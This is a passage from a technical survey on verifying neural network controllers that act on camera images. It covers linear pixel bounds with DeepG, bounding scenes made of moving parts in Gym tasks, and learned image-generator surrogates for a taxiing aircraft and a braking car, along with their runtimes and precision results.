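For any given p, these lines are 0.25 apart, half the width of the interval.

The second pixel stays at 1 until p reaches 1, then falls to 0.5. Its interval is [0.5, 1], and its lines are

1.25 − 0.5p ≤ second pixel ≤ 1.5 − 0.5p.

Suppose the controller subtracts the first pixel from the second to measure the contrast between them. The intervals only bound the contrast between 0 and 1. With the lines, the −0.5p terms cancel, which gives the exact range of 0.5 to 1. If the controller brakes whenever the contrast falls below 0.3, the analysis can rule out braking only by using the lines.

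The advantage disappears if the analysis drops p and keeps only each line's extreme values. The first pixel's lines then give [−0.25, 0.5]. Brightness can't be negative, so the analysis can cut this to [0, 0.5], the original interval. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes interval bounds as the special case in which both lines have zero slope.

### Cutting the scene into moving parts

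Estornell and colleagues cut the scene into parts and give each its own motion, because the links of a two-link robot arm can turn in different directions. Each part also has a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 showing how much of each pixel the part covers. Most earlier work on moving images applied one rotation or shift to the whole picture, which does not work for such an arm.

The experiments use three standard simulated tasks from Gym, a collection of control problems. In Pendulum, the controller has to swing a single arm upright. In CartPole, it has to balance a pole hinged on top of a cart by moving the cart sideways. In Acrobot, it has to swing a two-link arm upwards.

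Acrobot's first link only rotates, so one number, its angle θ1, describes its motion in the image. The second link rotates by its own angle θ2 and also shifts with the end of the first. If the first link is r pixels long, the second link's motion has three parameters:

r cos θ1, r sin θ1 and θ2.

Acrobot's full state consists of four variables, the two angles and the speeds at which they change. The speeds do not affect any individual image, but if a controller needs them, the method can feed them to the network as inputs alongside the pixels.

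The three parameters introduce a small error because the algorithm gives each its own range, although the first two depend on the same angle. If r is 30 pixels and θ1 lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the ranges of those two parameters include impossible positions where the second link starts 1.3 pixels beyond the end of the first. If θ1 varies by only one degree, the largest gap is about 0.3 pixels.

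### How DeepG bounds a moving pixel

Estornell and colleagues bound each part's pixels and mask with DeepG, a program written to test image classifiers and introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019). For each pixel, DeepG finds the lower line and the upper line in the same three steps.

1. It samples some values of the motion parameters and computes the pixel's value at each. It then finds the line that lies as close as possible to the samples without rising above any of them.

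2. It bounds how far this line rises above the true curve between samples. To do this, it divides the parameter range into pieces and computes the error at the centre of each. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the error can grow towards the piece's ends. The program keeps splitting the piece with the highest limit until the result is within a chosen tolerance.

3. It lowers the line by this bound, so that the line is below the curve everywhere.

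Balunović and colleagues give an example with one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. The second step shows that this line may be up to 0.08 too high, with a tolerance of 0.02. Subtracting both gives the final lower bound, 0.97 − 0.9φ.

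A constant lower bound could be no higher than 0.44, the darkest sample. The line fits the whole curve better, and at 0.1 radians it gives a much tighter bound of 0.88. At 0.7 radians, however, it gives only 0.34, which is looser than the constant.

The second step works only if the pixel's value changes continuously. DeepG's images meet this condition because each pixel in a rotated image is a blend of the four nearest pixels in the original. The drone's renderer doesn't meet it because its pixel values jump.

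DeepG outperformed an earlier interval method on classifiers. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the verifier certified 87.8% of handwritten digits with DeepG's linear bounds and 7.1% with interval bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the rates were 77% and 0%.

Bounding the whole transformation at once, as DeepG does, seems to contribute at least as much to this gain as using sloping lines. The interval method bounds each operation of the rotation separately, so errors build up. Balunović and colleagues also tried linear bounds on each operation separately. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, that method certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG and none for intervals.

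### Putting the picture back together

The next step layers the parts over the background. Let Y₀ be the background's colour at a pixel. For part i, let Yᵢ be its colour there and αᵢ its mask value, both after the part has moved. With n parts, numbered from back to front, the pixel's final colour is

Y = Y₀ ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ) + Σᵢ αᵢ Yᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ).

∏ denotes a product and Σ a sum. Blending works as it does for splats, except that masks replace opacities.

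For example, suppose the background has brightness 1, the cart 0.2 and the pole 0.6. At one pixel, the pole's mask is 0.25 and the cart's is 1, so the cart hides the background completely. The cart contributes 1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and the pole 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the pixel's brightness is 0.3.

DeepG has already bounded each αᵢ and Yᵢ by lines, but the formula multiplies them, and the product of two linear functions is usually a curve. CROWN therefore replaces each product with linear bounds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the standard McCormick relaxation for a product of two bounded quantities, which encloses the product between planes.

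The size of the region strongly affects this step. Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1. When both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the McCormick planes only bound it between 0 and 0.5. If each factor ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the bounds at the same point are 0.24 and 0.26. Narrowing both ranges to a fifth of their width makes the gap between the bounds 25 times smaller.

Estornell and colleagues report that blending adds little slack in their tests. They base this on pictures of the bounds before and after blending and give no separate measurement. The pictures also show wider bounds for the parts that move more, such as CartPole's pole and Acrobot's second link.

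### From pixels to the next state

The program then passes the linear bounds for every pixel to the controller. CROWN normally starts from a fixed range for each input, so Estornell and colleagues modified it to accept linear bounds. The modified version can cancel terms that two pixels share, as in the contrast example.

The result is a range of possible actions. The program applies the dynamics to this range and the range of current states, then puts a box around the possible next states. It computes new motion parameters and pixel bounds for that box and repeats these stages at each time step. Because every stage is sound, the reachable set is also sound.

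But as printed, the algorithm passes only separate ranges of states and actions to the dynamics, so it loses the link between each state and its action. As in the earlier example of a vehicle steering towards zero, the box can then grow even though every real state moves inward. Better pixel bounds cannot fix this, because the error arises even when the action range is exact.

Estornell and colleagues expect that analysing several steps at once or splitting the problem into cases would give tighter results. Akinwande and colleagues analyse several steps together, which preserves the relations between the steps. This analysis takes so much computing time that they use it only where faster methods have failed.

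### Tests on the three tasks

Estornell and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network for each task and image size. The largest images are 100 by 100 pixels in colour, or 30,000 numbers, about four times as many as in the drone's images. The table shows the time in seconds to bound one observation, excluding the controller and the dynamics.

| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
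|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The time grows more slowly than the number of pixels. A 100-by-100 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 25-by-25 one, but took 12 times as long for Pendulum, about five times as long for Acrobot and less than four times as long for CartPole. At the largest size, Acrobot and CartPole, which each have two moving parts, took at least four times as long as Pendulum, which has one.

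The paper measures precision by comparing the computed boxes with simulated states. For each state variable, it takes the distance from the box's upper limit to the highest sampled value. If the box allows a pole angle of up to 0.12 radians and the highest sample is 0.10, the distance is 0.02. It adds these distances up across the variables and does the same for the lower limits. This measure, called slackness, can overstate the error because the samples may miss extreme states. It also adds angles to speeds, so its values are hard to compare between tasks.

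In all three tasks, the boxes became looser as the number of steps increased. Estornell and colleagues report that the boxes remained useful for several steps. The widening was most noticeable for the angle of Acrobot's second link. The tests do not check the boxes against a safety limit, such as a maximum angle for the pole, so they do not show whether the boxes are tight enough to prove safety.

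The tests also don't compare the lines with interval pixel bounds. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* makes that comparison, but with a learned camera model. Over 20 steps of CartPole, interval propagation gave a safety-margin range 53 times as wide as linear bounds did. For Pendulum, the range was 1.8 times as wide. The linear method took about 0.8 seconds per starting box in CartPole, compared with 0.07 seconds for intervals. These figures cover the controller as well as the camera, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the pixel bounds.

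### Why finer images gave looser bounds

Higher resolution tended to give looser reachable sets, especially in Acrobot, where slackness grew faster with 100-by-100 images than with smaller ones. Estornell and colleagues say that finer images may be harder to bound, or that the controllers trained on them may behave less predictably. Each image size had its own controller, so the tests can't separate these explanations.

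The geometry makes the first explanation plausible. If a pole is 40 pixels long in the finest image and 10 in the coarsest, turning it by one degree moves its tip by 0.70 of a pixel in the fine image and 0.17 in the coarse one. A pixel near the tip therefore goes through more of its brightness curve in the fine image, and a single line fits that part of the curve less well.

Using the same controller at both resolutions could test this. An extra layer could average each four-by-four block of a fine image and pass the result to the controller trained on coarse images. Averaging is linear, so it would add no error. If the reachable sets were still looser with fine images, the pixel bounds would probably be the cause.

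### What a wider region costs

Estornell and colleagues report that DeepG takes longer when the motion parameters have wider ranges, because it has to search a larger range for places where a line crosses the true curve. A later version, Super-DeepG, makes this cost easy to calculate. Cohen and colleagues divide the parameter range into N equal slices, where

N ≥ L × width / (2 × tolerance)

and L is the Lipschitz constant. With L at 29 per radian and a tolerance of 0.001, a one-degree range needs about 250 slices and a six-degree range about 1,500. With several parameters, the program needs N slices along each, so the three parameters of Acrobot's second link would need N³ cells. The original DeepG splits only where its limits are highest, which can avoid much of this work.

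Wider ranges also give looser lines. In the edge example, halving the range to between 0.75 and 1.25 reduces the gap between the lines from 0.25 to 0.125. If the range lies entirely on one side of 1, the pixel's brightness follows a straight line and the gap is zero.

In a control loop, these effects build on each other. Looser pixel bounds allow more actions, which lead to a larger box of next states, whereas CamVerif's cubes never grow. The larger box gives wider motion ranges, so the next image takes longer to bound and has looser bounds.

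Splitting the initial region can slow this growth. Cohen and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on handwritten digits, dividing the range into six-degree pieces in one test and one-degree pieces in another. The smaller pieces raised the share of certified images from 86% to 98%. They also cut the time per image from 1.14 to 0.40 seconds, because the program could use fewer samples and a looser tolerance.

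The amount of computation that splitting adds depends on which variables appear in the image. Halving the ranges of all four of Acrobot's state variables gives 16 pieces, but they share only four sets of angle ranges. Four image bounds are therefore enough at the first step, and computing them would take about 105 seconds at the largest size. At later steps, the speeds will have changed the angles, so each piece may need its own image bound.

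*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes a method that uses several connected line segments per bound instead of smaller pieces. In the edge example, two segments would match the first pixel's lower bound exactly. With six-degree pieces, the method certified 91% of the digits, compared with Super-DeepG's 86%, but took 28.3 seconds per image.

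Super-DeepG was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG in one test, though it ran on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU. It also works as the first layer of a network in auto_LiRPA, a library that includes CROWN, which should make it fairly easy to use in a control loop. Faster pixel bounds would leave time there for more splitting.

### From benchmark tasks to vehicles

The method requires dividing the scene into known parts, each with a mask and a known motion. This is easy for a cart and a pole against a plain background. In the drone's scenes, nearby trees shift across the image faster than distant ones, so each tree would need its own mask and motion. The blending formula would then multiply dozens of uncertain masks together.

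The parts are flat pictures that the program shifts or rotates. When a camera flies past a building, another wall comes into view, and no shift or rotation of the original picture can show it. The formula also layers the parts in a fixed order from back to front, so it can't represent two objects that swap which one is in front.

Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs the system's state and dynamics, even though the controller sees only images. They consider the analysis well suited to controllers trained in simulation, but using it for a real vehicle would also require a guarantee that the camera images match the simulated ones.

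## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

The methods so far all start from an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of triangles or the two borders of a runway. Such descriptions are rarely available for real surroundings, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter. An alternative is to train a camera surrogate, a network that produces images from states, and verify the controller with the surrogate in place of the camera. This avoids having to model the scene, but the proof applies to the surrogate's images rather than the camera's.

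### A stand-in for a runway camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, introduced this approach with an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p in metres from the centreline and its heading error θ. A camera on the wing takes a picture, which software reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The controller's network estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers, and the aircraft steers at an angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

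The camera can produce different images at the same p and θ, because the centreline is dashed and a dash may or may not be in view. The surrogate therefore has two extra inputs, called latent variables, which select one of the possible images for a state.

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 images they recorded in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, along a 200-metre stretch of runway. It consists of two competing networks, a generator that turns a state and the latent variables into an image, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish generated images from recorded ones. Most verifiers at the time could not handle the generator's layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to reproduce its images.

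They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator. That version seemed to produce only images like those taken between two dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the moments when a dash is in view.

Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, two state variables and two latent variables. Like the hand-built camera network for the runway, it preserves the relations between pixels. It also makes splitting practical, because there are only four input ranges to halve instead of 128.

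In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a different kind of generator, the decoder of a variational autoencoder. They check, for example, that images of left turns lead to steering angles to the left, but they don't follow the vehicle from one step to the next.

### Following the aircraft over a grid

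Katz and colleagues followed the aircraft's motion using a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each covering 17 cm of position and 0.47 degrees of heading. For every cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. They had trained the generator on values from −1 to 1, but its images near the ends of that range often had visible flaws.

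The aircraft's equations of motion then turn each cell and its range of steering angles into a box of possible next states. The analysis marks every cell that overlaps this box as reachable and repeats the process from those cells.

For an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the reachable set shrank and stopped changing after 16 seconds, near the centre of the runway. Katz and colleagues also showed that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it.

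### Why the reachable set is too large

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two sources of overapproximation in this baseline method.

Within a step, the analysis keeps the range of steering angles but does not track which angle belongs to which state, as in the earlier example of a vehicle steering towards zero. Suppose the network estimates p and θ perfectly and all angles are small. After a second of steering, the heading error is about θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ, or 0.56θ − 0.74p, which varies by 0.39 degrees across one cell. The baseline adds the full range of steering angles to the full range of headings and gets 0.80 degrees, about twice as much.

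Between steps, the analysis rounds the result outwards to whole cells. Suppose a region starts as exactly one cell and moves up and to the right by 0.3 of a cell in each step, without growing. After one step it overlaps four cells. The analysis keeps all four in full, so after the next step the block overlaps nine. After ten steps, the computed set has 121 cells, although the real region never overlaps more than four.

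Re-boxing only after every second step would give 36 cells instead of 121. Halving the sides of the cells would reduce the computed area by the same amount but quadruple the number of cells to analyse. CamVerif never rounds its cubes to a grid, so it avoids the growth that rounding causes.

The taxiing aircraft's controller steers towards the centreline, which counteracts the growth of the reachable set. The set stops changing when this steering balances the outward rounding, so a controller that corrects errors slowly is harder to verify.

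### Joining the camera, the controller and the motion

Cai and colleagues reduce the error within a step by composing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one function, which takes the current state and latent values and returns the next state. Bounding this function directly preserves the link between each state and its steering angle.

The first attempt added the equations as an extra network layer and used the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. This failed because the steering equation contains a tangent, and an early, loose bound let the steering angle go past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite.

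The analysis switched to nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network and records which inputs produce them. It then replaced the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones plus a bounded error. This method works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

To reduce the error between steps, the analysis uses unrolling, which feeds the next state into another copy of the joined function. It encloses the reachable states in boxes again only after the last copy. It also computes the reachable set at each intermediate step, so it cannot miss an unsafe state at those steps. Each extra step adds a copy of the networks and two more latent variables.

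From a single starting cell, the baseline reached 18 cells after one step, and composition reduced this to 13. After two steps, the counts were 55 for the baseline, 40 for composition alone and 25 with both steps unrolled.

The differences persisted over longer runs. From the same initial region as in the 2021 test, the sets converged to 661, 383 and 240 cells. The baseline's final set was therefore 175% larger than the two-step method's. (The paper's conclusion calls this a reduction of 175%, but going from 661 to 240 is a reduction of 64%.)

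Unrolling two steps took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for one. If the time per cell stayed the same, one-step unrolling could use cells about a ninth as wide and high in those 3,955 hours. Cai and colleagues did not test smaller cells, but they did test cells twice as wide and high, for starts within 9 metres of the centreline. With these larger cells, the baseline and one-step sets left the runway after three seconds, while the two-step set stayed on it. Unrolling can therefore compensate for large cells, though in this case a finer grid seems likely to take less computing.

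### A braking car that never seems to stop

In the second test, a car must brake to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. Its state is its distance from the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. A 100-by-100 grid divides these ranges into cells that each span 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. The generator produces 32-by-32 greyscale images from the distance and four latent variables, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second.

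Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each of the 10,000 cells and found collisions from 3,463 of them. The one-step method proved none of the other 6,537 safe. The baseline is looser than the one-step method, so it could not prove any safe either.

In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speeds, the car is at least 59.4 metres from the other vehicle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it covers at most 1.5 cm in a step of 0.05 seconds. That is enough to cross into the next cell. The analysis then keeps that whole cell, as if the car could have moved 60 cm. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the other vehicle.

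Rounding also cancels the braking that should stop the car and end this process, unless the car brakes hard enough to stop within one step. From 0.3 metres per second, this requires a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared. With weaker braking, the car's speed is still above zero after the step, and re-boxing raises the upper limit back to 0.3. The equations Akinwande and colleagues use for the same car give decelerations from 2.53 without brakes to 7.93 with full brakes.

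In general, re-boxing can cancel up to 0.3/T metres per second squared of braking, where T is the time between re-boxings. The table applies this formula to the results of Cai and colleagues, who also tested slower control rates. (An appendix to their paper appears to swap the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, so the table follows the main text.)

| Control rate | Steps joined | Time between re-boxings | Braking cancelled, at most | Cells proved safe |
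|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 1 | 0.05 s | 6 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 Hz | 2 | 0.10 s | 3 m/s² | 384 |
| 10 Hz | 1 | 0.10 s | 3 m/s² | 390 |
| 20 Hz | 3 | 0.15 s | 2 m/s² | 2,669 |
| 5 Hz | 1 | 0.20 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2,859 |
| 10 Hz | 2 | 0.20 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2,892 |
| 10 Hz | 3 | 0.30 s | 1 m/s² | 5,739 |
| 5 Hz | 2 | 0.40 s | 0.75 m/s² | 5,883 |
| 5 Hz | 3 | 0.60 s | 0.5 m/s² | 6,035 |

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between re-boxings, so one step at 10 Hz gives nearly the same count as two steps at 20 Hz. A larger network with colour images also gave nearly the same counts at 10 Hz, with 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells for one, two and three steps.

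Lowering the control rate makes the proof easier but also changes how the car behaves. At 5 Hz, simulated runs from 3,617 cells ended in collisions, 4.4% more cells than at 20 Hz. Smaller cells would not change the car's behavior, and halving their height halves the amount of braking that rounding can cancel, just as doubling the time between re-boxings does.

### Splitting where the actions differ

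A uniform grid uses the same cell size everywhere, even where a large cell would be enough. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* describes a method that starts with the whole initial region and splits only the pieces it cannot decide.

Its surrogate has no latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. On the four test systems, it gave safety-margin ranges 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a generator with latent variables did. The comparison favours the simpler design because three of the systems are Gym tasks, where the image depends only on the state. In those tasks, latent variables add variation that the camera never shows. On a real road, a surrogate without latent variables cannot represent changes in lighting.

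If an undecided piece seems to contain both safe and unsafe starting states, no bound can prove the whole piece safe or unsafe, so the method cuts it at the expected border between them. A statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulated runs predicts this border. If all the states in a piece seem to have the same outcome, the bounds are probably too loose, so the method makes the cut that most separates the controller's actions.

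To choose that cut, the program tries halving the piece along each side. It simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs over all steps. It then cuts along the side with the largest total.

For example, one CartPole test covers cart speeds from −0.2 to 0.2 metres per second. A single image does not show speed, so splitting this range in half does not change the controller's first action. But the centres of the two halves are −0.1 and 0.1 metres per second. If two carts kept those speeds, they would be 8 cm apart after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, so the later images and actions differ.

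The table shows how much of the initial region each rule left undecided after 800 seconds, for the two systems with four-dimensional initial regions. All the rules used the same network bounds.

| How the program splits a piece | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every side | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Halve the widest side | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Halve the side along which the predicted safety margin varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% |
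| Halve the side that most affects the current action | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% | 55.55% |

Halving every side of a four-dimensional piece produces 16 new pieces, while the action-guided rule produces two. The rule based on the current action also produces two but does much worse, so making fewer pieces is not enough. That rule never cuts along the cart's speed, because the current image doesn't show how fast the cart is moving. The choice of rule mattered less on the two-dimensional MountainCar task, where every rule that used the statistical model left about 1% undecided.

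The paper also measures how much of the excess width comes from the surrogate and controller rather than from the equations of motion. For boxes with sides 1% as long as the initial region's, the surrogate and controller accounted for 36% to 62% of the excess, depending on the system. For sides of 10%, they accounted for 83% to 96%. Most of the excess width in large regions therefore comes from the images, which explains why splitting by their effect on the controller works well.

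The final verdicts still come from sound bounds, so if the statistical model is wrong, the program wastes time on poor splits but does not certify an unsafe piece.

### Latent variables that mean something

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In a generative adversarial network, the latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 don't correspond to any known range of weather or light. In their colour version of the braking system, the only latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The car's state sets the shapes in the image, and the sun's height changes their brightness and colour.

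This surrogate, called a stochastic world model, has 28,591 trainable parameters and took about 30 seconds to train. The verifier lets the sun's height change freely between steps, so the analysis covers cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds. The resulting bounds are sound but probably looser than necessary.

Akinwande and colleagues also developed a new verification procedure. They first tested it on Cai and colleagues' grey-image generator, for which 38% of the cells were still undecided at 20 Hz. The new procedure decided all 10,000 cells, finding collisions from 3,464 and proving the other 6,536 safe. It took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the previously undecided cells.

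The procedure carries a box forward from each cell without rounding it to the grid after every step. This alone proved 2,208 cells safe, whereas the one-step method of Cai and colleagues had proved none. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that rounding to the grid was a major reason the one-step method failed.

Tighter bounds and splitting settled another 551 cells. The procedure split cells into 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 pieces, and up to 12 by 12 for three difficult cells. Most of the remaining cells needed a backward analysis, which starts from the collision and overapproximates the states that could lead to it in the time left. If the forward box at some step lies outside this set, the car is safe. This analysis was run on the pieces that were still open and settled 3,774 cells.

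Unrolling several steps settled only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why it helped so little. One possible reason is that their method had already removed the rounding that made unrolling so useful to Cai and colleagues.

In the colour version, the procedure has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498. Of the other 1,825, it has not yet analysed 1,822. This version replaces the original benchmark's distance-estimating network because that network's attention layers are hard to bound. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure completed 120 proofs with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type. However, the replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 38 cm compared with 17 cm.

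### How closely the images match

A proof that uses an image generator in place of the camera applies to the original system only if the generator can produce the images that the camera takes, or at least images that lead to the same actions. Katz and colleagues checked this by searching for the closest generated image to each training image. In the worst match, the edge line of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle. This test can reveal which kinds of recorded images the generator fails to produce, but it can't check conditions that nobody recorded.

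Akinwande and colleagues compared images from several surrogates with recorded frames. The table gives the root-mean-square error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Images | Surrogate | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.449 |
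| Braking, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking comparison may be unfair to the older generators because Cai and colleagues' unpublished training images may show different scenes from the test frames. Even so, the best braking surrogate has a typical error of 12% of the full brightness range.

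An analyst could try to cover the gap by widening every generated pixel value by a fixed margin. Katz and colleagues proposed, as future work, combining their generator with noise. But for the braking images, the margin would have to exceed the typical pixel error of 0.12, since some pixels are further off. Even 0.12 is about four times the change allowed in the robustness tests described earlier, and the verifier ran out of time on some of those tests.

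The controller's response may be a better measure of the surrogate's accuracy than the pixels, because many differences in an image do not affect steering or braking. The deterministic surrogate's training therefore also penalises differences in the controller's action. On MountainCar, this reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018 and the deviation from the original trajectories from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range, although the image error rose slightly. For the braking system, the deviation was still 4.45%.

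A surrogate trained this way is partly tuned to one controller, so a new controller may need a new surrogate. These figures are averages over tested states, and a single untested image could still cause a collision.

### What a proof about a learned camera is worth

Critics object that the proof covers only the surrogate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, note that earlier replacements for the perception system have either no soundness proof or only a probabilistic one. People who use surrogates accept this limit. Cai and colleagues, who call their generator a cGAN, write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world", and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera.

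Katz and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric link between state and image. Hand-built scenes are also models, and Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the drone proofs by Habeeb and colleagues cover only one scene and one camera model. Such a proof doesn't cover a real road with moving shadows, which may also be outside the range of images a generator can produce.

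A scene modeled by hand is easier to check than a learned generator, because nobody can list what a generator leaves out. Anyone who reads the drone's scene file, for example, can see that it contains no shadows. However, a generator could learn from real photographs of places that would be very hard to model by hand.

The surrogates described here have not yet used that advantage, because their training images came from simulators. A simulator is a hand-built scene, so these proofs have two gaps, between the surrogate and the simulator and between the simulator and the real world. Interval images would avoid the first gap for a simple simulator, but no method covered so far can directly bound a renderer with realistic lighting and weather. In that case, a surrogate may be the only practical alternative to relying on test runs alone.

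### Bounding the perception error instead

Some methods skip the image and model only the errors in the network's estimate of the state. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) do this for a lane-following car in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. For each part of the state space, they work out how far the estimate can stray while the car stays safe, then count how often the real network stays within that limit. With at least 300 simulated images per part, they can say with 90% confidence that the true share is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Păsăreanu and colleagues use 11,108 images of a taxiway to estimate how often a network mistakes one range of positions or headings for another. For example, when the aircraft was heading roughly straight, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. A model checker uses these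 rates to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, with a confidence interval to account for the limited number of images. Both methods can handle large perception networks because they only have to run the networks, without computing bounds on their outputs. But their figures apply only if the test images represent what the vehicle will see, and neither method rules out every collision for the real camera.
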